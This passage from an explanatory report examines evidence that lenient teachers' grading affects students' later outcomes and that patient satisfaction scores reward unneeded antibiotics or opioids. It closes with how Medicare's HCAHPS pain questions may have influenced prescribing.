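where *i* is the student and *j* the teacher. They also made a separate estimate of how readily each teacher passed students who would otherwise have failed. To avoid mistaking one unusual class for a lenient teacher, they judged each teacher's leniency in a given year from the teacher's grading in other years.

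The table shows the effects of having math and English teachers who were, on average, one standard deviation more lenient for one year.

| Outcome | Higher grades in general | Passing more students |
|---|---|---|
| Math score the next year, Los Angeles | Down 0.024 standard deviations | No effect |
| Graduating from high school within five years, Los Angeles | Down 0.8 percentage points | Up 0.5 points |
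| Graduating from high school within five years, Maryland | Down 0.1 points | Up 0.2 points |
| Enrolling in college the next year, Maryland | Down 0.6 points | No effect |
| Yearly earnings after high school, Maryland | Down $56 to $145 | Up slightly for the first three years |

Students who could get a B or an A for less work seem to have learned less. Students in danger of failing benefited from a teacher who let them pass, because they were less likely to repeat a year and more likely to graduate. But some of that benefit may be short-lived, and these students were also less likely to complete a bachelor's degree.

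Denning and colleagues estimate that one such lenient teacher costs their students a total of $213,872 in lifetime earnings for each year of teaching. Spread over about 92 students, that is roughly $2,300 each, or less than half a percent of lifetime earnings. The lifetime figure is a long extrapolation from yearly estimates that are small but fairly consistent. It assumes that the percentage loss in the first six years after high school continues for a whole career.

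In *Variability in the Grades Teachers Give*, McKenzie and Allensworth (2025) reached a more favorable conclusion about lenient teachers in Chicago. They compared the grades students received from a ninth-grade teacher with their grades in the same subject the following fall. If students across the district average 3.0 in both years, but one teacher's students drop from 3.5 to 3.0, that teacher appears to be half a point too lenient.

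Students whose ninth-grade teacher was one standard deviation more lenient than average finished high school with an average grade 0.064 points higher and were 0.4 percentage points more likely to graduate. The gains were larger, at 0.140 points and 1.4 percentage points, for students whose teacher was one standard deviation more effective than average, where an effective teacher is one whose students did well the following year.

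These results do not make a good case for easy grading. Part of the gain in students' final average is presumably automatic, because the generous ninth-grade mark counts toward it. More importantly, McKenzie and Allensworth compared lenient and strict teachers who were equally effective. If leniency makes students learn less, their grades the next year should fall, and the method would attribute that harm to poor teaching instead of leniency. Lenient teachers did tend to be less effective, with a correlation of −0.48. When McKenzie and Allensworth further adjusted for differences between schools, leniency had a slight negative link with tenth-grade grades and with scores on the ACT, another college entrance exam.

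The two studies also agree more than they seem to. Denning and colleagues found that teachers who passed more students raised graduation rates, and the benefit in Chicago could also come mostly from passing more students. Neither study suggests that students learn more when a teacher raises Bs to As.

Most of the inflation at selective colleges is of that second kind. At Harvard the complaint is about too many As, and Wellesley's policy mostly reduced the number of As too. But in Taiwan, professors facing a tenure review also failed fewer students. Some of those students may have been better off passing, though the drop in later grades at Keng's university suggests that most were not.

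## Do patients give higher scores for treatment they do not need?

They do in telemedicine, where a patient who gets an antibiotic for a cold over a video call is much more likely to give the doctor five stars than one who gets nothing. In ordinary clinics and emergency departments the difference is usually small or absent, and two of the three main studies of opioids found no link with scores. But these averages include many patients who never wanted the drug. Patients who ask for something and don't get it often give noticeably lower scores.

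Unneeded treatment is easier to identify than lenient grading. Nobody can say exactly what grade an essay deserved, but for some diagnoses medical guidelines are clear that an antibiotic won't help. If patients give doctors higher scores for prescribing one anyway, there is little doubt that this is rater bias.

### Antibiotics for a cold

Antibiotics attack parts of bacteria, such as the cell wall, that human cells and viruses don't have. They therefore don't work against viruses, which multiply inside the patient's own cells. Viruses cause colds and most other infections of the nose, throat and airways, so most people who take an antibiotic for one of these infections get no benefit but still run the risks. Pulia, Hesse and colleagues (2020), in *Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing for Respiratory Conditions Does Not Improve Press Ganey Patient*, mention serious drug reactions and a form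 of colitis that kills about 12,800 Americans a year. Unnecessary prescriptions also speed up the spread of resistant bacteria.

The clearest evidence that patients reward these prescriptions comes from Martinez, Rood and colleagues (2018), in *Association Between Antibiotic Prescribing for Respiratory Tract Infections and Patient Satisfaction*. The study covered 8,437 visits to 85 doctors on a US telemedicine platform over three and a half years, according to NEJM Journal Watch. All the visits were for types of respiratory infection that are usually viral. Doctors prescribed an antibiotic in 66 percent of them, another drug in 15 percent and nothing in 18 percent.

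According to Advisory Board (2018), 90 percent of patients who got an antibiotic gave the doctor five stars, compared with 86 percent of those who got another drug and 72 percent of those who got no drug. No other characteristic of the patient or the doctor was as strongly linked to the rating.

Individual doctors prescribed antibiotics in 19 to 90 percent of these visits, and those who prescribed more often tended to have higher ratings. The correlation was 0.41, so prescribing rates account for about 17 percent of the variation in ratings between doctors. Part of this association may have another cause, since doctors who prescribe freely may also be more agreeable in other ways.

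Patients seem to reward the prescription itself. Telemedicine patients usually rate the doctor before they have taken anything, so they are usually not crediting the drug for a cold that cleared up by itself within a week or two. Almost any prescription seems to raise scores, since patients who got another drug were nearly as satisfied as those who got an antibiotic.

Kambam, Salehian and colleagues (2024), in *Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice*, studied Included Health, a company that tries to limit antibiotic use. It trains its doctors and nurse practitioners in when to prescribe antibiotics and how to talk to patients about them. Patients rated 47,695 of its visits for colds and bronchitis between May 2021 and April 2022. Only 15 percent of those visits ended with an antibiotic. Of the patients who got an antibiotic, 97.7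 percent gave five stars, compared with 95.6 percent of those who got another drug and 92.4 percent of those who got no drug.

The gap between an antibiotic and no prescription was therefore about 5 percentage points, compared with 18 on the other platform. The gap could be smaller mostly because nearly everyone at Included Health gives five stars, rather than because the training worked. Researchers often compare percentages like these with an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 90 percent chance is odds of 9 to 1. An odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's, so a ratio of 1 means that the groups don't differ. Before adjustment, the odds ratio for an antibiotic against no prescription was nearly the same on both platforms, at about 3.4 for Included Health and 3.5 for the other. Adjusting for the diagnosis and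 other differences between visits lowered the Included Health figure to 2.56.

Bad ratings were also much more common without a prescription. Of the 10,967 Included Health patients who were prescribed nothing, 265 (about one in 40) gave one star, compared with 10 of the 7,074 who got an antibiotic. Patients who were prescribed nothing were about 17 times as likely to give the lowest rating.

### Clinics and emergency departments

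Pulia and colleagues expected to find the same preference in two Midwestern emergency departments that use the Press Ganey survey. They looked at 613 visits from 2010 to 2016 for respiratory conditions that don't routinely call for antibiotics. About 57 percent of the patients who got an antibiotic gave the top rating, compared with 64 percent of those who didn't. After adjustment, the odds ratio for a top rating with antibiotics was 0.78 (95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 1.14).

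That interval includes 1, so the study found no statistically significant effect. An odds ratio at the interval's upper end, 1.14, would raise the share of best ratings from 64 percent to about 67 percent. Antibiotics might therefore have pleased these patients slightly, but a preference as strong as the one in telemedicine is very unlikely.

In *Low-Value Antibiotic Prescribing and Clinical Factors Influencing Patient Satisfaction*, Sharp and colleagues (2017) found that patients with acute sinusitis, which seldom needs antibiotics, were slightly more likely to give high scores after visits with an antibiotic. They studied 5,169 visits at Kaiser Permanente Southern California, where doctors get a small bonus for average scores of at least 9 out of 10. Patients gave a score of at least 9 after 79.5 percent of visits with an antibiotic and 75.4 percent of visits without one. The adjusted odds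 ratio was 1.24, with a confidence interval from 1.00 to 1.55, so the result is barely statistically significant.

At that rate, a doctor would have to prescribe about 25 needless courses of antibiotics to gain one more favorable score. Seeing their own primary care doctor had a much larger effect on patients' scores, roughly doubling the odds of a favorable one. One weakness is that about nine in ten patients got an antibiotic, so only about 500 visits ended without one.

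Much more data is available from England, but the data compares whole practices rather than individual patients. Ashworth, White and colleagues (2015), in *Antibiotic prescribing and patient satisfaction in primary care in England*, combined prescribing records from 7,800 general practices with a national patient survey. Nearly a million people answered the survey, about 36 percent of those asked, according to the team's conference summary, *Antibiotic prescribing and patient satisfaction in primary care*. The volume of antibiotics prescribed was the best predictor of overall satisfaction among 13 measures of prescribing.

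The effect was still small. A practice that prescribed 25 percent fewer antibiotics could expect scores 0.5 to 1 percent lower, according to MDDUS's *Patient satisfaction ratings linked to antibiotic prescribing* (2015), a news item from a British organization that defends doctors in legal disputes. Because practices' scores are close together, that drop would move the practice down 3 to 6 percentile points in the national ranking.

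Averages for whole practices can't show whether the patients who got antibiotics were the ones who gave high scores. For example, a practice where it's easy to get an appointment will probably see more people with colds and so prescribe more antibiotics, but its patients may be happier because of the appointments.

*Help-seeking and antibiotic prescribing for acute cough* (2016), a study of Chinese primary care, found a stronger link between antibiotics and satisfaction. The odds ratio for higher satisfaction was 2.8, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3.9. The few patients who got antibiotics did not recover faster by a statistically significant amount. Patients may therefore reward a prescription even when they see a doctor in person.

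The table compares the four US studies.

| Study | Setting | Favorable rating with an antibiotic | Favorable rating without one | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martinez and colleagues | Telemedicine | 90% | 72% (no drug at all) | About 3.5, unadjusted |
| Kambam and colleagues | Telemedicine, trained doctors | 97.7% | 92.4% (no drug at all) | 2.56 |
| Sharp and colleagues | Sinusitis visits in one health system | 79.5% | 75.4% | 1.24 |
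| Pulia and colleagues | Emergency departments | 57.0% | 63.7% | 0.78 (not significant) |

The two studies of in-person care conflict less than they seem to. Their intervals overlap between 1.00 and 1.14, so a very small preference for antibiotics would fit both. The main disagreement is between telemedicine and the other results in the table.

### Why telemedicine may be different

Part of the gap comes from how the studies made their comparisons. The telemedicine figures compare an antibiotic with no prescription, while the other two studies included patients who got a different drug in the group without an antibiotic. If any prescription pleases patients, this makes the difference in those two studies look smaller. It can't account for the whole gap, because even in telemedicine, patients who got an antibiotic were somewhat happier than those who got another drug.

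A telemedicine visit also gives the patient very little else to rate. The average call at Included Health lasted nine minutes, whereas someone who spends three or four hours in an emergency department can judge the wait, the nurses, the noise and the doctor. In Pulia and colleagues' study, the time patients waited to see someone was the only thing that clearly affected ratings after adjustment.

Timing probably matters as well. Patients using an app rate the doctor while they are still pleased or annoyed about the prescription. Patients who get a mailed survey answer it later, when the cold may have gone whatever the doctor did. Researchers do not seem to have surveyed some patients immediately and others later, so this is a guess. But French students' ratings of their teachers changed with the date of the exam and the release of grades.

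The sinusitis study doesn't support another possible explanation, that patients accept a refusal more readily from a doctor they know and trust. The odds ratio for an antibiotic was 1.59 among patients who saw their own doctor and 1.15 among those who saw someone else. Neither figure was statistically significant, but the difference is the opposite of what we would expect if this explanation were right. Patients generally rate a familiar doctor more highly, but that doesn't show that they mind a refusal from that doctor less.

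People who use telemedicine for a cold may also differ from other patients. Someone who just wants reassurance might wait a few days, while someone who wants an antibiotic has a good reason to book the quickest call.

Staub, Pellegrino and colleagues (2022), in *Association of antibiotics with veteran visit satisfaction and antibiotic expectations*, surveyed 432 US veterans who had visited a clinic in the Tennessee Valley system with a respiratory infection. On a scale from 18 to 90, average satisfaction was 67.7 among those who got an antibiotic and 66.9 among those who didn't, which is no real difference. But veterans who said they expected antibiotics for such infections gave scores 4.4 points lower than the others.

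Being refused an antibiotic may matter a lot to patients who expect one. Staub and colleagues checked veterans' memories of whether they had received an antibiotic against medical records. Among veterans who correctly remembered not getting one, those who had expected an antibiotic scored their care 16.6 points lower than those who hadn't.

That comparison involves at most 32 people, and their memories may not be reliable. Some answered the survey more than two years after the visit, and over a third of those who remembered getting an antibiotic hadn't got one. An unhappy patient might also decide afterwards that they had expected more.

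An earlier study of cough in several countries, *Are Patient Views about Antibiotics Related to Clinician Perceptions, Management and Outcome?* (2013), separated patients who expected antibiotics from those who hoped for them. About 95 percent of all patients were satisfied. Those who expected or asked for an antibiotic were no less satisfied than the rest. Only patients who had hoped for one were less satisfied when they didn't get it (odds ratio 0.39). This may be because someone can expect a prescription out of habit without particularly wanting it.

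Differences in what patients want could explain why so many studies find little or no effect. If one patient in ten badly wants an antibiotic and the rest don't care, the average score will barely change even if refusal makes the patients who want one furious. Doctors are also more likely to prescribe antibiotics to patients who want them, and in the veterans' study patients who expected antibiotics gave lower scores in general. A plain comparison between patients with and without a prescription then puts many of the harder-to-please patients in the group that got one, which can hide any effect of the prescription on scores.

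### Opioids

Opioids such as oxycodone are a harder case, because they do relieve pain. A patient who gives a high score for good pain relief may be judging the care fairly, even if the drug was a poor choice in the long run. The risks are also far larger. About 15,000 Americans died in 2015 from overdoses involving prescription opioids, according to *Do primary care providers who prescribe more opioids have higher patient panel* (North, Crane and colleagues, 2018).

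In the main emergency-department study, published in 2014, Schwartz and colleagues matched Press Ganey surveys from 4,749 patients at two hospitals with the patients' medical records. About 30 percent of the patients had received an opioid in the department, and their average scores were no different from those of the other patients.

North and colleagues also found no link between opioid prescribing and satisfaction, this time in primary care. They compared 77 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota over a year. Some wrote fewer than two opioid prescriptions per 100 patients and others as many as 64. The survey asked patients whether they were satisfied with their pain treatment. The amount of opioids a clinician prescribed accounted for less than 1 percent of the differences in those answers, and adjusting for how sick the patients were didn't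 change the result.

However, this design could hardly have detected a preference for opioids. The clinic surveyed a random sample of its patients, whether or not they had pain. Only about 1,400 of its roughly 105,000 adult patients had signed the agreement it used for patients taking opioids under supervision. Most respondents had presumably never received an opioid from the clinician they were rating. Even if every patient on opioids had given a perfect score, the clinicians' averages would not have changed much.

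The study still suggests that doctors at a clinic like this one wouldn't raise their average score by prescribing more opioids. North and colleagues suggest concentrating on other things, because patients who were more satisfied with their pain treatment also tended to rate the clinician higher on qualities such as empathy and attention. This correlation isn't strong evidence either, because patients who like a doctor tend to give high marks on every question.

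Unlike the other two studies, Sites and colleagues (2018) found a positive link between opioid use and satisfaction by looking at patients who used opioids over a longer period. In a national survey of American adults with back pain, arthritis and similar conditions, those who filled opioid prescriptions repeatedly were more likely to be among the most satisfied with their care than those who used few or none.

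Long-term opioid users' higher satisfaction has at least two explanations besides gratitude for the drug. These patients have usually found a doctor who will keep prescribing opioids, while those whose doctors refused may have changed doctors or stopped taking them. They also see their doctors often, and the sinusitis study suggests that patients like doctors they know. But if long-term users are more satisfied because of the prescription, refusing them will be much harder than refusing someone who has come in once with a sprained ankle.

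### When the doctor says no

Most of these studies compare patients who got a drug with patients who didn't, many of whom had never asked for it. Jerant and colleagues (2018) asked the more useful question of how satisfied patients were when the doctor refused a specific request. I.M. Matters (2017), an American College of Physicians publication, summarized the results when they first appeared online.

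Patients made at least one request in 897 of 1,319 visits, most often for a lab test. Clinicians agreed to 1,441 of the 1,691 requests, or 85 percent. Jerant and colleagues measured satisfaction with six questions from a standard survey and turned the answers into percentiles. They adjusted for factors including the patient's health, personality and worry about health, which should help separate the effect of a refusal from the effect of the patient being anxious or difficult.

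Refusals lowered satisfaction by different amounts, depending on what the patient had asked for:

- A referral to another doctor: about 20 percentile points.
- A new drug other than a painkiller or an antibiotic: about 20 points.
- Pain medication: about 11 points.
- A lab test: about 9 points.
- An antibiotic, a scan or another kind of test: no statistically significant difference.

The result for antibiotics is surprising given the telemedicine studies, but it may be imprecise. Clinicians refused only 250 requests across all seven types, so some types must have had very few refusals.

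This is the best evidence here that patients give doctors lower scores for refusing their requests. It doesn't show that patients reward unneeded care in particular, because Jerant and colleagues couldn't tell which requests were reasonable. Some refused patients may have been right to want a referral, and their lower scores would then be fair.

Refusals also lower a doctor's average by less than these figures, because there were only about 0.19 refusals per visit. If each one lowers a score by 10 to 15 points, a doctor who refuses at the usual rate would average only 2 or 3 points less than one who never refuses. The difference would be larger for a doctor who refuses more often or whose patients ask for more.

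### Can an explanation replace the prescription?

Patients who feel they understand their illness are more satisfied, whether or not they get antibiotics. Pulia and colleagues cite a study by Ong and colleagues, who interviewed 272 patients with bronchitis or colds at ten emergency departments. Of those who got antibiotics, 87 percent were satisfied with the visit, compared with 89 percent of those who didn't. Among patients who thought they understood their illness better after the visit, 92 percent were satisfied, compared with 72 percent of the others.

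That comparison can't prove that a good explanation raises the score, because a patient who liked the doctor is probably more willing to say that the doctor explained things well. To settle the question, researchers would have to train some doctors to explain refusals and compare their scores with those of doctors who didn't get the training.

The Included Health study comes closer because all its clinicians were trained, and they kept very high ratings while prescribing few antibiotics. Kambam and colleagues think the training helped. But the company had no untrained group for comparison, and its patients may have been easier to please.

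Longer visits also got better ratings there. Each extra minute raised the odds of five stars by about 3 percent, whether or not the patient got a prescription, while an antibiotic raised them by 156 percent. If both figures reflect real effects, and every extra minute helps equally, a doctor would have to talk for about half an hour longer to raise the odds as much as an antibiotic does. The average visit takes only nine minutes, so extra time can replace only a small part of the antibiotic's effect on the rating, although a minute spent on a good explanation may raise the rating more than an average minute does.

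Prescribing something harmless would be much quicker. Most patients at Included Health got a drug other than an antibiotic, usually one for their symptoms, such as a cough suppressant or nasal spray. These patients gave five stars more often than patients who got nothing, and the difference was more than half as large as the one for antibiotics. Prescribing these drugs spares patients the risks of an antibiotic, but it's less clear that all of the patients needed them.

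Patient ratings at a large urgent care network fell only slightly when doctors refused antibiotics more often. *Implementation of an Antibiotic Stewardship Initiative in a Large Urgent Care Network* (2023) reports that the average rating for respiratory visits went from 4.4 to 4.3 after a program to improve prescribing began. Patients who got no antibiotic gave an average of 4.2 both before and during the program, which suggests that the new refusals didn't make people especially angry. Patients who got an antibiotic still gave slightly higher ratings than those who didn't.

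Doctors can also compromise with a delayed prescription. The patient gets the prescription, or can collect it later, but is supposed to use it only if the illness doesn't improve. *Systematic review of patient-oriented interventions to reduce unnecessary use of antibiotics* (2020) covers several trials that measured satisfaction. In two British trials, patients given a delayed prescription were less satisfied than the comparison group, though the difference was statistically significant in only one. Trials in New Zealand and Spain found no significant difference. In another British trial, patients given booklets about antibiotics were slightly less satisfied than the others, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

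So doctors who refuse a prescription lose few points in most settings, and explaining the refusal probably recovers some of them. The trials provide little evidence that an explanation works as well as a prescription for patients who really want one.

### Do satisfied patients get better care?

If patients sometimes reward the wrong treatment, high scores could be a sign of bad care. The best-known evidence comes from *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton and colleagues, 2012), which followed nearly 52,000 American adults from a national survey and compared the most satisfied quarter with the least satisfied. The most satisfied spent about 9 percent more both on health care overall and on prescription drugs. They were less likely to visit an emergency department, but more likely to stay in a hospital and 26 percent more likely to die during the follow-up period.

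One explanation is that doctors please patients by agreeing to tests, drugs and operations they don't need, some of which harm them. But it's hard to see how 9 percent more spending could cause 26 percent more deaths. The confidence interval for the difference in deaths was also wide, from 5 to 53 percent, so the true figure may be much lower.

The usual objection is that the most satisfied patients are sicker. People with serious illnesses see their doctors often, get to know them well and depend on them. Sharp and colleagues' study makes this plausible, because older patients, patients with several chronic conditions and patients who saw their own doctor all gave higher scores. Old and sick people are also more likely to die, and Sharp and colleagues suggest that such differences among patients may explain why some researchers link satisfaction to good care and others to harm.

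Fenton and colleagues had anticipated this. They adjusted for patients' chronic diseases, self-rated health and use of care in the previous year. When they left out people in poor health and those with three or more chronic diseases, the link with deaths became stronger. This is a reasonable but incomplete answer, because a list of diagnoses doesn't show how severe a disease is. Someone whose only diagnosis was advanced cancer could still have been in the healthier group.

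Most other research, however, links higher patient ratings to better care. Doyle, Lennox and Bell (2013) reviewed 55 studies and found that patients who report better experiences generally get safer and more effective care. Boulding and colleagues (2011) found that hospitals with more satisfied patients had fewer readmissions within 30 days for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. Stein and colleagues (2015), cited by Kambam and colleagues, compared 4,605 American hospitals and also linked patients' perceptions to the quality of hospital care.

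The positive studies also have a weakness, since a rich or well-run hospital may have both friendlier nurses and better surgeons. But some of the things patients rate probably improve their health directly. A patient who understands the discharge instructions is more likely to take the right pills at home and less likely to come back with a complication.

Much of the conflict may come from what the studies compare. Studies that compare hospitals mostly reflect differences in how well the hospitals are run, which patients can partly see. Fenton and colleagues compared individual patients across the country, and differences in satisfaction between individuals depend more on their health, their relationship with their doctor and whether they got what they asked for. A hospital could therefore score well because its nurses are attentive, while its most satisfied patients are those who persuaded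 their doctors to order an extra scan.

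## Do doctors prescribe more because their scores count?

Some doctors say they prescribe more because their scores count, and a few describe giving patients drugs they would once have refused. But doctors also respond to patients' requests when no score is involved, so it is hard to tell how much the scores add. The best chance to find out came when Medicare tied hospital payments to a survey that asked about pain. There are some signs that hospitals managed pain better as a result, but little direct evidence that they prescribed more opioids. Patient satisfaction scores can't have started the opioid epidemic, and they probably contributed only a little to it.

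### What doctors say

Zgierska and colleagues analyzed a survey that a state medical society ran between March and July 2012. The society emailed about 4,000 doctors and sent six reminders. Only 155 replied, and 131 of them answered the questions about patient satisfaction scores. Of these, 59 percent said part of their pay depended on the scores, and 20 percent said the scores had put their job under threat.

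Almost half of the doctors surveyed said they had given inappropriate care because of the scores. About half had ordered tests or prescribed antibiotics or opioids that they considered inappropriate. A third had admitted a patient to the hospital unnecessarily, and 18 percent had performed a procedure they thought the patient didn't need.

Doctors gain little by admitting to bad medicine, even anonymously, so these answers deserve some attention. But the sample is tiny and self-selected. The 63 doctors who reported giving inappropriate care because of the scores were almost half of the 131 respondents and less than 2 percent of the society's members. The true share of members could be far higher, but this survey can't show how much. Zgierska and colleagues also acknowledge that the respondents may have been weaker doctors with bad ratings and a grievance, and that fear of malpractice suits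 could have influenced the same decisions.

These doctors were probably complaining mostly about patient surveys other than HCAHPS, and about what their own employers did with the results. More than half of them worked in emergency medicine, and HCAHPS doesn't cover patients who go home from the emergency department. The survey of doctors also closed a few months before Medicare payments began to depend on HCAHPS. Sixty-three percent of the doctors could not give their own average score.

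In written comments reported by Zgierska and colleagues, some doctors described deliberately prescribing for the sake of their scores. One admitted to giving "a few pain pills to seekers" they would previously have refused, and the occasional antibiotic to a "frantic mother". Others thought that patients who wanted narcotics knew about the scores and threatened to complain. Steve Diaz, the chief medical officer of a Maine hospital, believed the influence was usually less conscious. He told KFF Health News that no doctor would openly admit to prescribing for a score, but that knowing about the ratings still affected decisions. If he is right, surveys of doctors will miss some of the effect.

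A smaller survey suggests that doctors can feel this pressure even when their pay doesn't depend on the scores. *The effect of patient satisfaction scores on physician job satisfaction and burnout* covers 107 doctors who treat spine pain. Fifty-four felt pressure to emphasize patient satisfaction, but only 23 said the scores affected their pay, so at least 31 felt the pressure without reporting any effect on their pay.

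### What happens when a patient asks

A doctor who gives in to a patient may be thinking of the score, but may also just want to be helpful or avoid an argument. Experiments with actors posing as patients show that a request can strongly influence what a doctor prescribes even when nobody will fill in a survey.

Kravitz and colleagues (2005), in *Influence of Patients' Requests for Direct-to-Consumer Advertised Antidepressants*, sent actors to 152 doctors in three US cities. The doctors had agreed to take part but did not know which patients were actors. Some actors described major depression, which antidepressants can treat. Others described an adjustment disorder, which is a reaction to a stressful event. *Serotonin and Depression* points out that doctors don't usually prescribe antidepressants for adjustment disorders. The actors asked for the antidepressant Paxil by name, asked about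 medicine in general, or made no request.

| Condition | Asked for Paxil | Asked for medicine in general | Made no request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depression | 53% got an antidepressant | 76% | 31% |
| Adjustment disorder | 55% got an antidepressant | 39% | 10% |

For the adjustment disorder, asking for Paxil made a prescription more than five times as likely. This was before the HCAHPS survey existed, so requests lead to some unneeded treatment whether or not anyone measures satisfaction. But agreeing to a request isn't always bad medicine. Doctors offered an antidepressant to fewer than a third of the depressed patients who didn't ask, so requests also helped in some cases.

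Some of these requests start with advertising. In 2006, only the United States and New Zealand allowed drug companies to advertise prescription medicines to the public. Almasi, Stafford and colleagues debated the practice that year in *What Are the Public Health Effects of Direct-to-Consumer Drug Advertising?* Almasi and Stafford thought the expectations raised by advertising could lead to excessive prescribing, but might also make the drugs work better through a placebo effect.

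Requests for painkillers had a narrower effect. *Physician assessments of drug seeking behavior* describes an experiment in which doctors saw a patient with sciatica, nerve pain that runs down the leg, and said what they would prescribe. When the patient asked for oxycodone, 20 percent of doctors would have prescribed it, compared with 1 percent when the patient didn't ask. But the share who would have prescribed any narcotic rose only from 55 to 66 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

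So the request mostly changed which narcotic the patient got. More than half of the doctors would have prescribed one without being asked, which suggests that their own habits mattered more than the patient's demands. But the doctors were responding to a staged case, and they might be more or less willing to refuse a real patient in person.

Patients can also influence a doctor without asking for anything. *The Role of Health Care Communication in Treatment Outcomes*, a review of research on conversations between doctors and patients, describes this subtler pressure as more common than direct requests. For example, a patient might mention that they needed antibiotics for the same cough last winter. Experiments that test only direct requests probably underestimate how much patients' wishes influence doctors.

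### Is it the patient's demand or the doctor's motive?

Doctors who had their own reasons to prescribe a drug may blame the patient for the prescription. This is a particular concern in China, where hospitals have long made money from the drugs their doctors prescribe.

Currie, Lin and Zhang (2011), in *Patient Knowledge and Antibiotic Abuse*, sent pairs of simulated patients with the same flu-like complaints to the same Chinese doctors. One patient in each pair asked a question that showed some knowledge of when antibiotics are appropriate, and doctors prescribed fewer antibiotics to that patient. The doctors may have assumed that the other patient wanted antibiotics, or they may have found it easier to sell drugs to someone who knew less.

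Currie, Lin and Meng (2014) tried to separate these explanations in *Addressing Antibiotic Abuse in China*. Some of their simulated patients indicated they would buy the medicine elsewhere, so the hospital would earn nothing from the prescription. Doctors prescribed antibiotics to these patients much less often, even when the patients had asked for them. The researchers concluded that financial incentives, rather than patients' demands, caused most of the overuse. This is the clearest evidence from these experiments against the idea that doctors overprescribe because patients insist.

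An experiment in Mali points the other way. Lopez, Sautmann and Schaner offered clinics a discount on malaria tablets (*Does Patient Demand Contribute to the Overuse of Prescription Drugs?*, 2022). In some cases they told patients about the discount, and in others they told only the health workers, who could decide whether to mention it. If health workers were the ones pushing treatment, telling patients should have made little difference.

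Telling patients about the discount raised its use by 35 percent and malaria treatment overall by 10 percent, and the additional patients who were treated rarely had malaria. When only the health workers knew about the discount, they didn't use it to sell more of the more expensive injections. Patients' demand was therefore causing at least some of the unneeded treatment in these clinics.

The two results are consistent if doctors promote drugs mainly when they profit from them. Most American doctors earn nothing extra from prescribing an opioid or an antibiotic, which makes them more like the health workers in Mali. But a bonus for high patient satisfaction scores can give them a financial reason to prescribe what a patient asks for, if refusing lowers their scores.

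### The HCAHPS pain questions

The original HCAHPS survey asked patients whether they had needed medicine for pain, and 73 percent said yes. Those patients then reported how often staff had controlled their pain well and how often staff had done everything they could to help with it. Two CMS officials, Tefera and Lehrman (2016), described the wording in *The HCAHPS Survey, Pain Management, and Opioid Misuse*, where they defended the questions against critics.

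The table shows how the questions changed, based mainly on CMS's *National Implementation of the Hospital Consumer Assessment of Healthcare Providers and Systems* (2018).

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| October 2006 | CMS starts the survey nationally |
| March 2008 | CMS publishes hospitals' results for the first time |
| October 2012 | Hospital payments begin to depend on the scores, including those for pain |
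| October 2017 | The pain questions stop counting toward payment |
| January 2018 | New questions ask how staff talked about pain |
| October 2019 | CMS removes the new questions too |

Critics thought the payment rule punished hospitals for refusing opioids. Only "always" answers counted toward payment, so a hospital got no credit when a patient said their pain was "usually" controlled. Someone recovering from major surgery may have some hours of bad pain whatever the staff do, and another dose is one of the quickest ways to shorten them. Nancy Foster of the American Hospital Association told KFF Health News that doctors were being told not to prescribe opioids and also to reduce pain to zero.

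In 2013, the American Medical Association asked CMS to suspend the pain scores until someone had shown that they were a valid measure of quality. On the medical blog KevinMD (2016), one doctor recalled campaigning for four years against patient satisfaction scores as a barrier to safe prescribing. Time wrote that a doctor who refused to prescribe a patient's preferred painkiller might have cost the hospital money, because Medicare was distributing about $1.5 billion based partly on patient surveys.

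The pressure peaked in April 2016, when Physicians for Responsible Opioid Prescribing, led by Andrew Kolodny, asked CMS to remove the questions, which it blamed for "encouraging aggressive opioid use", according to BioCentury's *Group asks CMS to remove pain questions from hospital survey* (2016). The American Hospital Association (2016) wanted CMS to stop using the questions for payment but keep asking about pain, publish the answers, and eventually return better questions to the payment formula.

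### How much money was at stake?

Tefera and Lehrman replied that the questions didn't mention opioids or recommend any kind of treatment. They also calculated how little the answers affected a hospital's income. In fiscal year 2016, pain was one of eight equally weighted parts of the HCAHPS score. HCAHPS made up a quarter of a hospital's total performance score, and that total affected 1.75 percent of its base payments. The share that depended on pain was therefore

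$$\frac{1}{8} \times 25\% \times 1.75\% \approx 0.055\%$$

For a hospital with $100 million a year in base payments, that is about $55,000. The pain questions accounted for only a fraction of that sum, which would have been a poor reason to put patients at risk of addiction. CMS (2016) called their effect on payment "negligible".

The calculation is correct but leaves out other reasons for hospitals to care about the scores. CMS published them, and patients could use them to choose a hospital. *Better Hospitals*, a 2016 conference paper, estimated that patient satisfaction had a large effect on hospitals' finances between 2008 and 2014, a period that includes several years before Medicare began paying for it. A hospital manager might therefore care a great deal about satisfaction even if the Medicare bonus were trivial.

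A small incentive for the hospital could also become a large one for a doctor. If a hospital stands to lose $55,000 but ties 10 percent of a doctor's pay to patient ratings, the doctor's incentive has little to do with Medicare's formula. Tefera and Lehrman acknowledged that hospitals could use their own records to match survey answers to individual doctors. CMS strongly discouraged this but could not prevent it.

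Some doctors also overestimated the formula's effect. In *Clinical perspectives on hospitals' role in the opioid epidemic*, a hospital doctor described it as though a hospital would not get paid if it failed to control patients' pain. The hospital would have lost about a twentieth of one percent at most. Like the Harvard teachers' belief that heavy workloads lowered their scores, this belief could affect behavior even though it was wrong.

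CMS partly accepted this argument. In 2016, the government proposed taking the questions out of the payment formula and said it wanted to remove "even the perception" of financial pressure to overprescribe, according to HealthLeaders. When it announced the final decision that November, CMS (2016) maintained that there was no empirical evidence that the questions affected prescribing. The change applied to payments from fiscal year 2018, which began in October 2017, according to the AAMC, an association of American medical colleges.

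According to the U.S. Pain Foundation, the replacement questions asked patients how often staff had talked with them about how much pain they had and how to treat it. A hospital could do well on these by having nurses discuss pain more often, whatever drugs its doctors prescribed. But some critics worried that staff would still feel pressure to prescribe. A presidential commission on the opioid crisis recommended changes, Congress passed a law on the subject in 2018, and CMS dropped the questions for patients discharged from October 2019 onward.

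### Did the payments change prescribing?

The ideal test would compare changes in opioid prescriptions at hospitals subject to the payment rule with changes at exempt ones, such as small rural hospitals and those in Maryland. Published studies of the rule have mostly looked at survey scores instead of prescriptions. The economists Dhaval Dave and Kosali Simon lead a federally funded project on hospital payment incentives and opioid prescribing, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research.

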